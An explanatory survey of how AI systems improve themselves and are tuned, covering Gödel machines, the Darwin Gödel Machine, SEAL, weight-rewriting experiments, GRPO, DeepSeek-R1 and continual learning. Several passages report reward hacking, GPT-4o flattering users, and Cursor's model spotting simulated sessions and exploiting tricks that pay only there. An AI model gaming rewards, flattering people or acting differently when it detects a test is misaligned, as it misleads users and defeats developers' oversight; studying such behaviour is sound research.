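The time an agent spends learning also counts, so a slow learning method must bring enough extra reward to make up for the time it takes. Each change shares the credit for everything that follows, so an early change can be kept just because it makes later learning easier. The weakness is that each change is tried only once, in circumstances that may themselves be changing. If a heating controller changed its policy in March, warmer weather would raise its reward whether or not the change was any good. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that the agent must generalise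 from a single experience, and that nobody can say how fast it will improve. They report large reductions in search time over a series of increasingly complex environments. The method was not widely adopted, and Schmidhuber (2011) described it as "waiting to be re-discovered" in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets out a theoretical design that replaces the record of reward in his earlier work with a mathematical proof. The *Gödel machine* starts with two programs. One interacts with the environment and could be an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, what is known of the environment, and the reward to maximise. When the machine finds a new program and a proof that switching to it now would produce more expected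 reward than leaving the code unchanged, it switches. The new program may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber argues that a change of this kind is globally optimal, so the machine cannot get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one. This is because the proof has to show that switching now beats leaving the code alone and continuing to search. The argument holds only relative to the axioms, so a machine with a wrong description of its environment could prove that a harmful change was useful. Even with correct axioms, the machine has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof, and a real machine would also run out of time before it found proofs of many others.

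The practical difficulty is proving that even an apparently obvious improvement will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a software-testing tool to a coding agent. A tool built for one set-up may confuse the agent in another, and nobody has axioms from which to prove whether it will.

### Testing changes instead of proving them

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* uses test results to decide which changes to keep. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system selects an agent from an archive, and that agent examines logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then takes a programming test. Any version that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system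 is more likely to select agents with high scores and few offspring.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of problems in a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The full benchmark gives the fairer figure, because scores are often inflated when the same small set of tasks is used both to select the best agent and to measure it.

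The useful changes were mundane. Agents gained tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage, and they began to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. Some of the gain may therefore come from using more computation on each problem. The changes also helped with another model and another benchmark. When the team replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the original's result. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, as the agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, against the original's 20.0.

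Two comparisons help explain the result. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improved agents could not help make later improvements, and progress tapered off after a good start. In the other, the system kept only its latest working version, so one bad change could hold back everything after it. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a stricter rule for keeping agents would have discarded them.

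Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is better at modifying itself. This is plausible because self-modification is a coding task, and the first comparison supports it. The system cannot change the language model's weights, the benchmark, or the way it manages the archive and picks parents. One run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks.

Other systems relax some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents make the modification procedure itself editable. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This resembles the old success-story idea of crediting a change with what it later makes possible.

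### Changing the model's own weights

Coding agents like these improve the program around a model. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method that changes the model itself by training it on material it writes. Given a passage of text, the model writes a *self-edit*, such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. An inner loop trains the model on the self-edit. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and an outer reinforcement learning loop rewards the self-edits that led to the best answers, so the model learns to write better ones.

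The team tested a model with 7 billion weights on passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset.

| Training material | Correct after one passage (%) | Correct after 200 passages together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's untrained notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0 | 43.8 |

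After two rounds of reinforcement learning, SEAL's notes were slightly better than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Later rounds added little. In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose the settings for its own training on visual puzzles. It succeeded in 72.5 per cent of attempts, up from 20 per cent before reinforcement learning. With settings chosen by people, it solved all the puzzles. The test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the team had picked puzzles it knew were solvable.

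SEAL improves how a model learns from a text, so it arguably counts as self-improvement in the strong sense, though only to a limited extent. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, while SEAL's can only supply data and settings to a fixed training method. SEAL also needs a set of questions with known answers for each passage. Scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to train and test a whole model. As edits accumulate, the model gradually forgets earlier passages.

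In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the training method altogether. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, a programming session in which it could read and replace its own weights, along with its graded answers to practice math problems. The software blocked all ordinary training. The model could run itself up to 20 times, either to compare edited and unedited versions on the same problems or to inspect its internal activity. The software tested a proposed edit on reserved problems before the model chose whether to submit or withdraw it.

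The model submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew in the other five. The original model answered 57.2 per cent of 490 new problems correctly, and the edited versions answered 57.8, 61.3 and 63.8 per cent correctly. The smallest gain could easily be due to chance, but the other two are unlikely to be.

The researchers present these scores as showing a model that keeps improving, since each submitted edit replaced the one before. However, every session restarted from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Three independent results will appear in rising order one time in six by chance. The test before submission also predicted the size of the gains poorly. It showed a gain of 2.5 points both for the edit that later gained 0.5 and for the one that later gained 6.6.

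The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in each of the model's 48 linear-attention layers, which carry information forward through a text. The original model often reached a result and then repeated itself until it hit the limit of 16,384 tokens (word fragments), which counted as a wrong answer. The edit cut the share of answers that hit this limit from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent, a drop slightly larger than the gain in accuracy. The model mostly became better at finishing its answers, which is useful, but there is little sign that it learned any mathematics.

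Smaller models from the same family did badly. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edits because almost all its code failed. The 4-billion version broke itself repeatedly and withdrew its changes at the end. The 9-billion version added random noise to its weights and submitted the result, and its score fell from 47.5 per cent to zero.

The team also tested repair by overwriting eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model with very strong noise. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, which raised the copy's score from zero to 33.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the original. It also altered 19 healthy matrices, and without those changes the copy would have scored 55.0 per cent. The fault was easy to spot because one weight was 1,397 times the matrix's median, and weaker noise had not broken the model. But the model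 found the fault without being given its location, and the repair also restored most of the copy's ability to answer questions about images.

### AI research as a slower loop

AI developers run a larger version of this loop when they use their current models to write code and conduct experiments for the next ones. Each round changes a whole generation of models, including the training data and methods. The developer's staff judge the result using benchmarks and their own assessments, and people still choose the goals and pay for the computers. A round takes months, and the model that helps with the work is usually not the one that improves.

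The discovered learning rule is a small example, since researchers can use it to train agents that had no part in finding it. The DeepMind team concludes that automated methods may lead the design of future reinforcement learning algorithms. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues described weight rewriting as a path towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which each improved system helps produce the next. They want every new version to undergo a safety evaluation and receive a person's approval before anyone uses it.

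Researchers disagree about whether such gains compound. They could, because research ability also improves. If a better model halves the time needed to build its successor, and that successor does the same, progress speeds up without more staff. Zhang and colleagues hope for this kind of self-accelerating progress. Their comparison with a fixed modifier is some evidence for it, since gains last longer when the modifier improves too, but it does not show that each gain comes faster than the last.

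One reason for doubt is that only part of the work may speed up. Suppose a new model takes a year to develop, half of it spent programming and half waiting for training runs and test results. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, development still takes 0.55 years. Even infinitely fast programming would leave half a year. Better models could also reduce the waiting, for example by choosing fewer and more informative experiments, so much of the disagreement is about how much they can reduce it. Testing already takes much of the time in the small systems, and a more capable system may need harder tests.

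The other reason is that improvements may become harder to find. SEAL's gains shrank after two rounds, but this could be a limit of its fixed training method that a freer system might not share, so it is weak evidence about AI research as a whole. A more direct test would be to have the edited 27-billion-parameter model run the next session on itself and see whether it finds better edits than the original did. Fan and colleagues leave that for future work.

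## How reinforcement learning tunes language models during training

Systems that rewrite their own code or weights are still experimental. The reinforcement learning behind language models in everyday use is closer to AlphaZero's, where a fixed learning rule improves a policy during training. The policy is the language model, the state is the text so far, and each action adds one token. The reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. Unlike AlphaZero, a language model has already learned to write before it receives any reward. Developers call that first phase *pretraining* and everything after it *post-training*. Reinforcement learning tuning is the part of post-training in which the model learns from its own outputs.

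### Why pretraining comes first

During pretraining, a network predicts each next token in a text, and the learning rule raises the probability of the token that came next. The developer chooses the texts and stops training after a planned amount. One open model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Pretraining uses no reward, and the network's predictions don't affect which text it receives next.

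AlphaZero skipped pretraining and began reinforcement learning with a random network. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is not yet practical for language models because the number of possible actions is enormous and a random network would almost never earn a reward. A chess game between two random players sometimes ends in a win, but a random string of tokens is practically never a correct proof.

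After pretraining, developers usually add some *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates example answers. This teaches it to respond to a request instead of continuing the text. The examples may come from people or other models.

### Rewards from human preferences

No program can check whether a letter of apology is any good, but people can usually say which of two letters they prefer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, converts such preferences into a *reward model* and then trains the language model to produce answers that people prefer. The reward model is a second network that gives each answer a score r. In the usual version, the difference between two scores is a prediction about people's choices:

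P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. If they keep choosing B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Once the reward model predicts well enough, it can score millions of new answers without further human work.

The developer chooses the prompts, and a language model can judge the answers in place of people. For its R1 model, DeepSeek used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of answers. It ran each comparison four times, with the two answers in random order, and dropped pairs with close scores. It used the remaining 66,000 pairs to train a reward model for helpfulness. It trained a second reward model, for safety, on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

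A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained against it will learn to give answers that exploit its errors. This problem, called *reward hacking*, limits how long developers can train this way. DeepSeek's last training stage ran for 1,700 steps but used preference rewards only in the final 400, because longer use led to reward hacking. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025, when an update caused GPT-4o to flatter users.

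### Rewards from checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can check the model's answers. A math problem may have a single numerical answer, and a programming exercise may come with tests that the code must pass. Developers call rewards based on such checks *verifiable rewards*. They still choose the questions and need a correct answer or a set of tests for each one.

DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with two such rewards, weighted equally, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. The company avoided reward models for these tasks because large-scale training tends to exploit them. A rule that checks the final answer is harder to exploit, although it gives full reward to a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. Training can therefore run much longer than with preference rewards. It normally stops when the developer has used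 its planned computing budget or the gains have become too small.

### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek's learning rule, *group relative policy optimisation* or GRPO, is a version of the policy gradient. An actor-critic method would need a second network, often about as large as the language model, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO avoids this by having the model answer each question several times and comparing the answers with one another. The *advantage* of answer i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is:

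Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model gives eight answers to a question and two are right. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. A right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes every token in the two right answers more probable and every token in the six wrong ones less probable.

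| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to discourage |

A single success among failures is reinforced most strongly. But if all eight answers fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A common remedy, described in NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), is to filter out such questions and train on those of intermediate difficulty. Another is to have the model learn more from its failures. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues have the model write a reflection on its first attempt and try again, then reinforce the second attempt if it succeeds. They report gains of up to 81 per cent on complex multi-step tasks and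 up to 11 per cent on reasoning with tools.

The full GRPO objective adds two restraints. With ρ for the ratio of the new policy's probability of an answer to that of the version that wrote it, training maximises the average of:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − βD

The clip function keeps ρ within a set range. If ε is 0.2, a right answer gets no further credit once it has become 20 per cent more probable, so one lucky success cannot change the model much before it produces new answers. D measures how far the model has moved from a *reference model*, usually an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving. The data stay close to on-policy, which also tends to reduce forgetting.

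### DeepSeek-R1 as a public demonstration

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base without supervised fine-tuning first. In each step, the model gave 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 1.6 passes through the questions. On AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high school mathematicians, the model's average score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the score reached 86.7 per cent.

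The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the training did not reward length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. In one clear intervention, at step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum answer length, and both scores and answer lengths jumped.

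R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek began training the released model, R1, with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational examples. It then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model again on selected outputs and other data, and finished with the stage that added preference rewards. That last stage raised the AIME score only from 78.1 to 79.8 per cent, but raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests, from 62.1 to 87.6 per cent. The kind of reward therefore strongly affected what the model improved at. Adding a reward for sticking to one language lowered reasoning scores slightly, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result easier to read.

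DeepSeek calls this process "self-evolution". R1-Zero improved through its own attempts, which is self-improvement in the ordinary sense. But people supplied the questions, the answer checker and the learning rule, and the pretraining texts already contained much mathematical reasoning. According to DeepSeek, this exposure let the base model generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

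### Practice in simulated user sessions

A coding agent's answer is a long series of actions, such as searching files, editing them and running tests. Developers can train it with the same kind of learning rule if they can simulate its working environment. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company behind the Cursor code editor did this. The company took an open model, Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining on a large amount of code, and then applied reinforcement learning in simulated user sessions.

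Each session runs on its own virtual computer with a codebase, a task and the real product's tools. Cursor has the model attempt each task several times, then never uses that task again. It chooses the mix of tasks to reflect common uses of its product, and adds more hard ones later in training. Cursor can save and copy a virtual computer's whole state, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

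Cursor's main reward depends on whether the model's code is correct, concise and well built. Other rewards cover communication and coding style, and penalties discourage habits such as leaving its own to-do lists unfinished. During training, the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used only the terminal. Cursor watches for such behaviour and occasionally adds a reward to correct it.

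Cursor also penalises effort, using a curve that rises quickly at first and then flattens:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns the model used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. For example, with k at 1 and q at 0.5, the first unit of effort adds 0.83 to the penalty and the hundredth adds 0.10. This gives the model a strong incentive to finish easy requests quickly but little incentive to give up on hard ones.

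Standard GRPO can exaggerate small penalties like this one. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but four score 1.00 and four score 0.99 because they took slightly longer. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the faster attempts an advantage of +1 and the slower ones −1, the same as if the slower ones had been wrong. Cursor therefore subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

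On CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3 per cent, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. The gain on public benchmarks was smaller. On SWE-bench Multilingual, for example, Composer 2 scored 73.7 per cent, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's tests and 73.0 in tests by its own developer. One would expect this difference from training for a particular product, since CursorBench draws its tasks from the work of Cursor's engineers. Composer 2 also had extra pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

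The simulation also has to be realistic because the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated session from a real one and then tries tricks that earn reward only in the simulation, as Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano explains in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Cursor stops updating the model when it picks a checkpoint to release, although it also runs a separate process that trains on live users.

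### Whether tuning adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

R1-Zero's first-attempt score rose fivefold, either because the model learned to solve new problems or because it became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish between these explanations with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 2 per cent of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2 per cent, but its pass@256 is about 99 per cent, because 256 attempts almost always include a success. If tuning raises the success rate on one problem to 90 per cent and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and pass@256 falls to 50 per cent. The tuned model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

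In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that tuned models solved more problems on the first attempt, but untuned base models solved more when given many attempts. They saw this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one training run, the share of training questions solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On Minerva, a set of math and science problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its tuned version at 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly every problem that the tuned models could. The researchers concluded that current tuning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and that the base model sets the limit. By contrast, a small model that imitated the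 written reasoning of a stronger one learned to solve new problems.

Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the base model's score over so many attempts. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the tuned model for 23 of 25. Programming results followed the same pattern, and code seldom passes a full set of tests by luck.

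Tool-using tasks seemed a better place to look for new abilities, because pretraining texts contain few examples of them. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 open base models with their released versions on three tool-use benchmarks, giving the base models a simple program to help them call tools. In 36 of the 42 comparisons, the base model gained more from extra attempts, up to 128, than the released one did. That measure can exaggerate the harm done by post-training, since a model that succeeds on its first attempt has less to gain from trying again. But there was also more direct evidence of harm on WebShop, a simulated online store, where tuning Gemma 4 31B raised the share of tasks that it never solved from 12.4 to 44.0 per cent, while raising the share that it always solved from zero to 26.0 per cent. The study measured the effect of all post-training,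 not reinforcement learning alone, and its main tests switched off the extended reasoning that much of this training is meant to improve.

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that most training runs are too short. During reinforcement learning, a model often settles early on a narrow set of answers, and the answers in each group are then too alike to compare usefully. *Scaling Up RL* describes how NVIDIA kept a model with 1.5 billion weights improving for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The team used varied tasks, encouraged unlikely tokens, and replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained whenever progress stalled. First-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. This is good evidence that long training keeps helping, but Yue and colleagues never disputed gains on first attempts. Cursor has more relevant evidence,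 because both the average score and the best of several attempts rose during Composer 2's training. The starting model might still catch up if it had many more attempts.

Small experiments can show more clearly what reinforcement learning adds, because researchers know exactly what the model learned beforehand. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a small network on rules for replacing strings of letters, one rule at a time. They then rewarded it for reducing a string to the right letter within 256 tokens. The harder problems took too many single steps to fit within that limit, so the network had to find shortcuts. Before tuning, it solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each, but afterwards it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several rules into one valid step,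 which the pretraining data never showed.

The network learned to solve problems on which it had always failed, even though a group of all-wrong answers provides no training signal. The two hardest levels were not in the training set, and 60 per cent of the training problems could be solved one rule at a time. The network could discover shortcuts on problems that it sometimes solved and then apply them to harder ones. It also benefited from comparing successes with failures. A simpler method that only imitated successful answers improved faster at first but then levelled off, because it also copied the invalid steps that some of them contained.

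Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they tuned Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. Before tuning, the model rarely solved the circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After tuning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts. On 7 of 9 test circuits, it also correctly used a simplification that training had never required.

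Other controlled experiments found less novelty. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained one version of a small model to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards, another by working backwards, and a third by working either way at random. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the model trained on both methods used the right one for each problem and scored at least 95 per cent. Models trained on only one method levelled off at about 60 per cent (forwards) and 50 per cent (backwards), and none learned the other method.

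Shen and colleagues saw both effects in chess. On easy puzzles, tuning mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also strengthened wrong ones. In their larger models, pass@1 rose steadily while pass@16 hardly changed.

These results are easier to reconcile if the effect of tuning depends on what the base model can already do. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes three cases. If the model already produces complete solutions occasionally, tuning makes them more frequent. If it has all the component skills but cannot combine them, tuning may teach the combination, provided the model sometimes produces a complete solution during training. If it lacks some of the skills, it probably needs more pretraining or examples first. In Qu's experiments with three small models,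 some versions could perform every component reliably but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A modest number of worked examples was enough for learning to begin.

Pretraining has to supply these components in a usable form. In the letter-replacement experiment, a network that saw enough shortening steps during pretraining, but rarely saw several in a row, did not reliably develop shortcuts later. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that a base model should already have the basic skills that post-training builds on. It accepts that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing reasoning, although prolonged training can extend it.

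The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 1,024 attempts will miss the solution about 90 per cent of the time. No finite test can prove that an ability was absent, but an ability that needs 10,000 attempts is of little use. The evidence for sharpening is broader because it covers many full-sized models, while the evidence for new procedures comes mainly from small, artificial tasks. That evidence is still strong enough to rule out the claim that tuning only sharpens. Tuning can build new procedures from skills a model already has, but there is little evidence that it can supply the skills themselves.

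### Tuning before release and improvement in use

Tuning normally ends at release, while *continual learning* carries on from there, under different conditions.

| | Reinforcement learning tuning before release | Continual improvement in use |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Questions and simulated jobs that the developer selects | Whatever users need done |
| Source of reward | Answer checkers, tests and reward models | Users' reactions and the visible results of the work, with automatic checks where they exist |
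| Resets and repeated attempts | The developer can restart a task and have the model try it many times | Usually one attempt, whose effects may be hard to undo |
| Timing of updates | Many during training, then none until the next version | Repeated during deployment, after each task or at longer intervals |
| Whether experience in use is kept | Not in the released weights, though the developer may keep records | Yes, in the weights, notes, tools or surrounding program |
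| Who approves a version | The developer's staff, before release | It varies: staff may approve each update, automatic tests may do it, or a change may take effect with no review |

The number of attempts at each task especially affects the learning rule. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer 2, says that a simulated task can have 16 or 128 attempts, while a real request normally has one. With only one attempt, GRPO has no group to compare. Failures also matter more in real use, because a person is waiting for the result. Cassano adds that users won't give feedback on a model that is too poor to use, so a developer first has to make it reasonably good in simulation.

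The difference between the two columns is a matter of degree, because what happens in use can still influence the next release. DeepSeek took some of the prompts for its helpfulness reward model from users who had agreed to share their data. A developer could also notice in March that its coding agent mishandles a certain kind of database, build training tasks from those failures, and release a better model in June. The model in use would learn nothing in the meantime, but the developer and its models together would improve from deployment. If the developer shortened that cycle from three months to a day, users would have good reason to call it continual learning, even though each checkpoint stayed fixed.

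## Whether a deployed system should keep learning

A shorter update cycle is useful only if new experience contains something the system does not already know. For example, an action might yield a reward of 1 on each of 100 trials and 0 on every later trial. By trial 100, three learners all estimate its reward at 1. The first then stops learning and keeps that estimate. The second continues to average all the rewards it has received. The third moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, as Q-learning does with a constant step size of 0.1 and no next state to consider.

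| Trials after the change | Frozen estimate | Running average | Constant step size of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

Suppose another action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the learner picks whichever action has the higher estimate. With a constant step size, the learner abandons the failing action after 7 trials. With a running average it does so after 101 trials, and with a frozen estimate it never switches.

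The running average is slow because each new reward moves it less than the one before. Watkins and Dayan's proof for Q-learning requires step sizes that shrink in this way, but it also requires an environment that never changes. In such an environment, the running average is the better choice. If the action gave a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 100 rewards would typically be off by 0.05 and would keep getting closer to the true value. The estimate with the constant step size would typically be off by about 0.11 however long it ran, because the latest rewards would keep moving it. Continuing to learn with a constant step size therefore adds error, even when the updates take no resources, and may bring no benefit in a stable environment.

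### Problems in which the best agents never stop learning

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, used this contrast to define a reinforcement learning problem as continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. It is hard to say exactly what it means to stop learning, because an agent that follows one fixed rule can still behave differently every day.

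Their answer starts from the set of fixed policies that an agent can choose among, which they call its *basis*. For a neural network, the basis could be every possible setting of the weights. A learning rule, such as gradient descent, picks a member of the basis after each new experience. The agent as a whole, λ, is a function that takes the history so far (every past action and observation) and gives a probability for each next action. It has stopped learning if there is a history h that could really occur, and a member b of the basis, such that:

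λ(hh′) = b(hh′) for every possible continuation h′

In words, the agent has settled on b and will behave like b from then on. A continual learner never settles. A problem is continual if all of the best available agents are continual learners.

Whether a problem is continual depends on the basis. Suppose one of two actions gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the rewards swap at rare and unpredictable moments. If the basis contains only the policies "always take the left action" and "always take the right action", the best agent has to keep switching between them forever, so the problem is continual. If the basis also contains the policy "repeat the last action if it was rewarded, otherwise change", an agent can settle on that policy and stop learning, because it is fixed and no agent can do better. The problem is then no longer continual, although the agent's observable behaviour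 is the same as before.

Abel and colleagues prove that, with one technical exception, any continual problem stops being continual under some other choice of basis. They argue that the choice is seldom arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit which policies an engineer can build and search. That is a fair defence for someone designing a network, but it leaves the status of language models ambiguous. If the basis is the set of possible weights, a released model that reads and revises its notes has stopped learning. If each member of the basis is a model together with one fixed set of notes, the same model is a continual learner as long as it keeps revising them.

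Their experiment used ten small grid worlds that shared the same squares but had different walls and rewards. On each step, the world had a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching to another, and the agent could not see which one it was in. Over 250 runs, Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more reward than Q-learning whose step size shrank to zero. This result is unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge, because they built the problem so that no policy in the basis could be best in all ten worlds. The experiment illustrates the definition well but gives little evidence of how many real problems are like that.

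### Environments without resets

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, with fixed probabilities and a fixed reward. Such a process has an optimal policy, and an agent that finds it has nothing left to learn, so stopping there seems natural. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that these assumptions seldom hold after release and that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual. They prefer the *history process*, also used by Abel and colleagues, in which the environment is a function e(h, a) that takes the entire history h and the next action a and gives the probability of each possible observation.

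This formalism drops the list of states to which the environment keeps returning, so "state" now means only the agent's own summary of its history. It also drops resets. AlphaZero could set up the board again after every game, but a heating controller cannot go back to an earlier day and try a different valve. If the owner insulates the loft, that event becomes part of the history, and the house may respond differently to every later action. The formalism can describe this change without treating it as a new problem.

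This generality means giving up convergence proofs such as the one for Q-learning, which rely on the Markov property. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge this loss and ask researchers to work out which weaker guarantees still hold. The history process also does not show that learning should continue, since it can describe checkers as easily as a city's traffic. Whether the best agent ever stops learning depends on the environment and on what the agent can represent.

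### A world bigger than the agent

An agent may need to keep learning even when the pattern around it never changes. Suppose a signal is 1 for 100 steps, then 0 for 100 steps, repeating forever. A very small agent can store only one number, its prediction of the next value. The best fixed number is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 on every step. An agent that moves its number a tenth of the way towards each new value has an average squared error of about 0.05. A slightly larger agent that could count to 200 would predict the signal perfectly and could stop learning.

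The small agent has to keep updating because it cannot hold the whole pattern. The *big world hypothesis*, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024, extends this to every agent. Under this hypothesis, the world is far more complex than anything inside it could represent, so any policy is a rough approximation, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. Sutton and Javed argue for it in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, on the grounds that the world contains other agents and two equally complex minds cannot each contain a full model of the other.

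Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, tried to make the hypothesis exact without imposing an artificial limit on the agent's size. They treat the environment as an unlimited computer and the agent as a program running in one finite part of it. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is an infinite grid of black and white cells that can carry out any computation. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent occupying a patch of the grid is always smaller than the grid, however much the patch grows.

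They then prove that the agent must keep adapting to do well at a goal they call *interactivity*, which rewards behaviour that grows more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past. This result is weaker than it may sound, because their experiments measure interactivity as the improvement in prediction over a copy of the agent that has stopped learning, so an agent that stops scores zero by definition. The proof that the agent is always limited applies widely, but the conclusion that it must never stop learning applies only to agents with this goal. A householder who wants a steady 20 °C has a different goal.

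*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that in a suitable test environment, a large increase in an agent's capacity should always bring a substantial improvement, with no diminishing returns. Checkers fails this test because a program that already plays perfectly gains nothing from more memory. Behdin and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mostly modify ordinary reinforcement learning tasks, for example by altering the rewards partway through.

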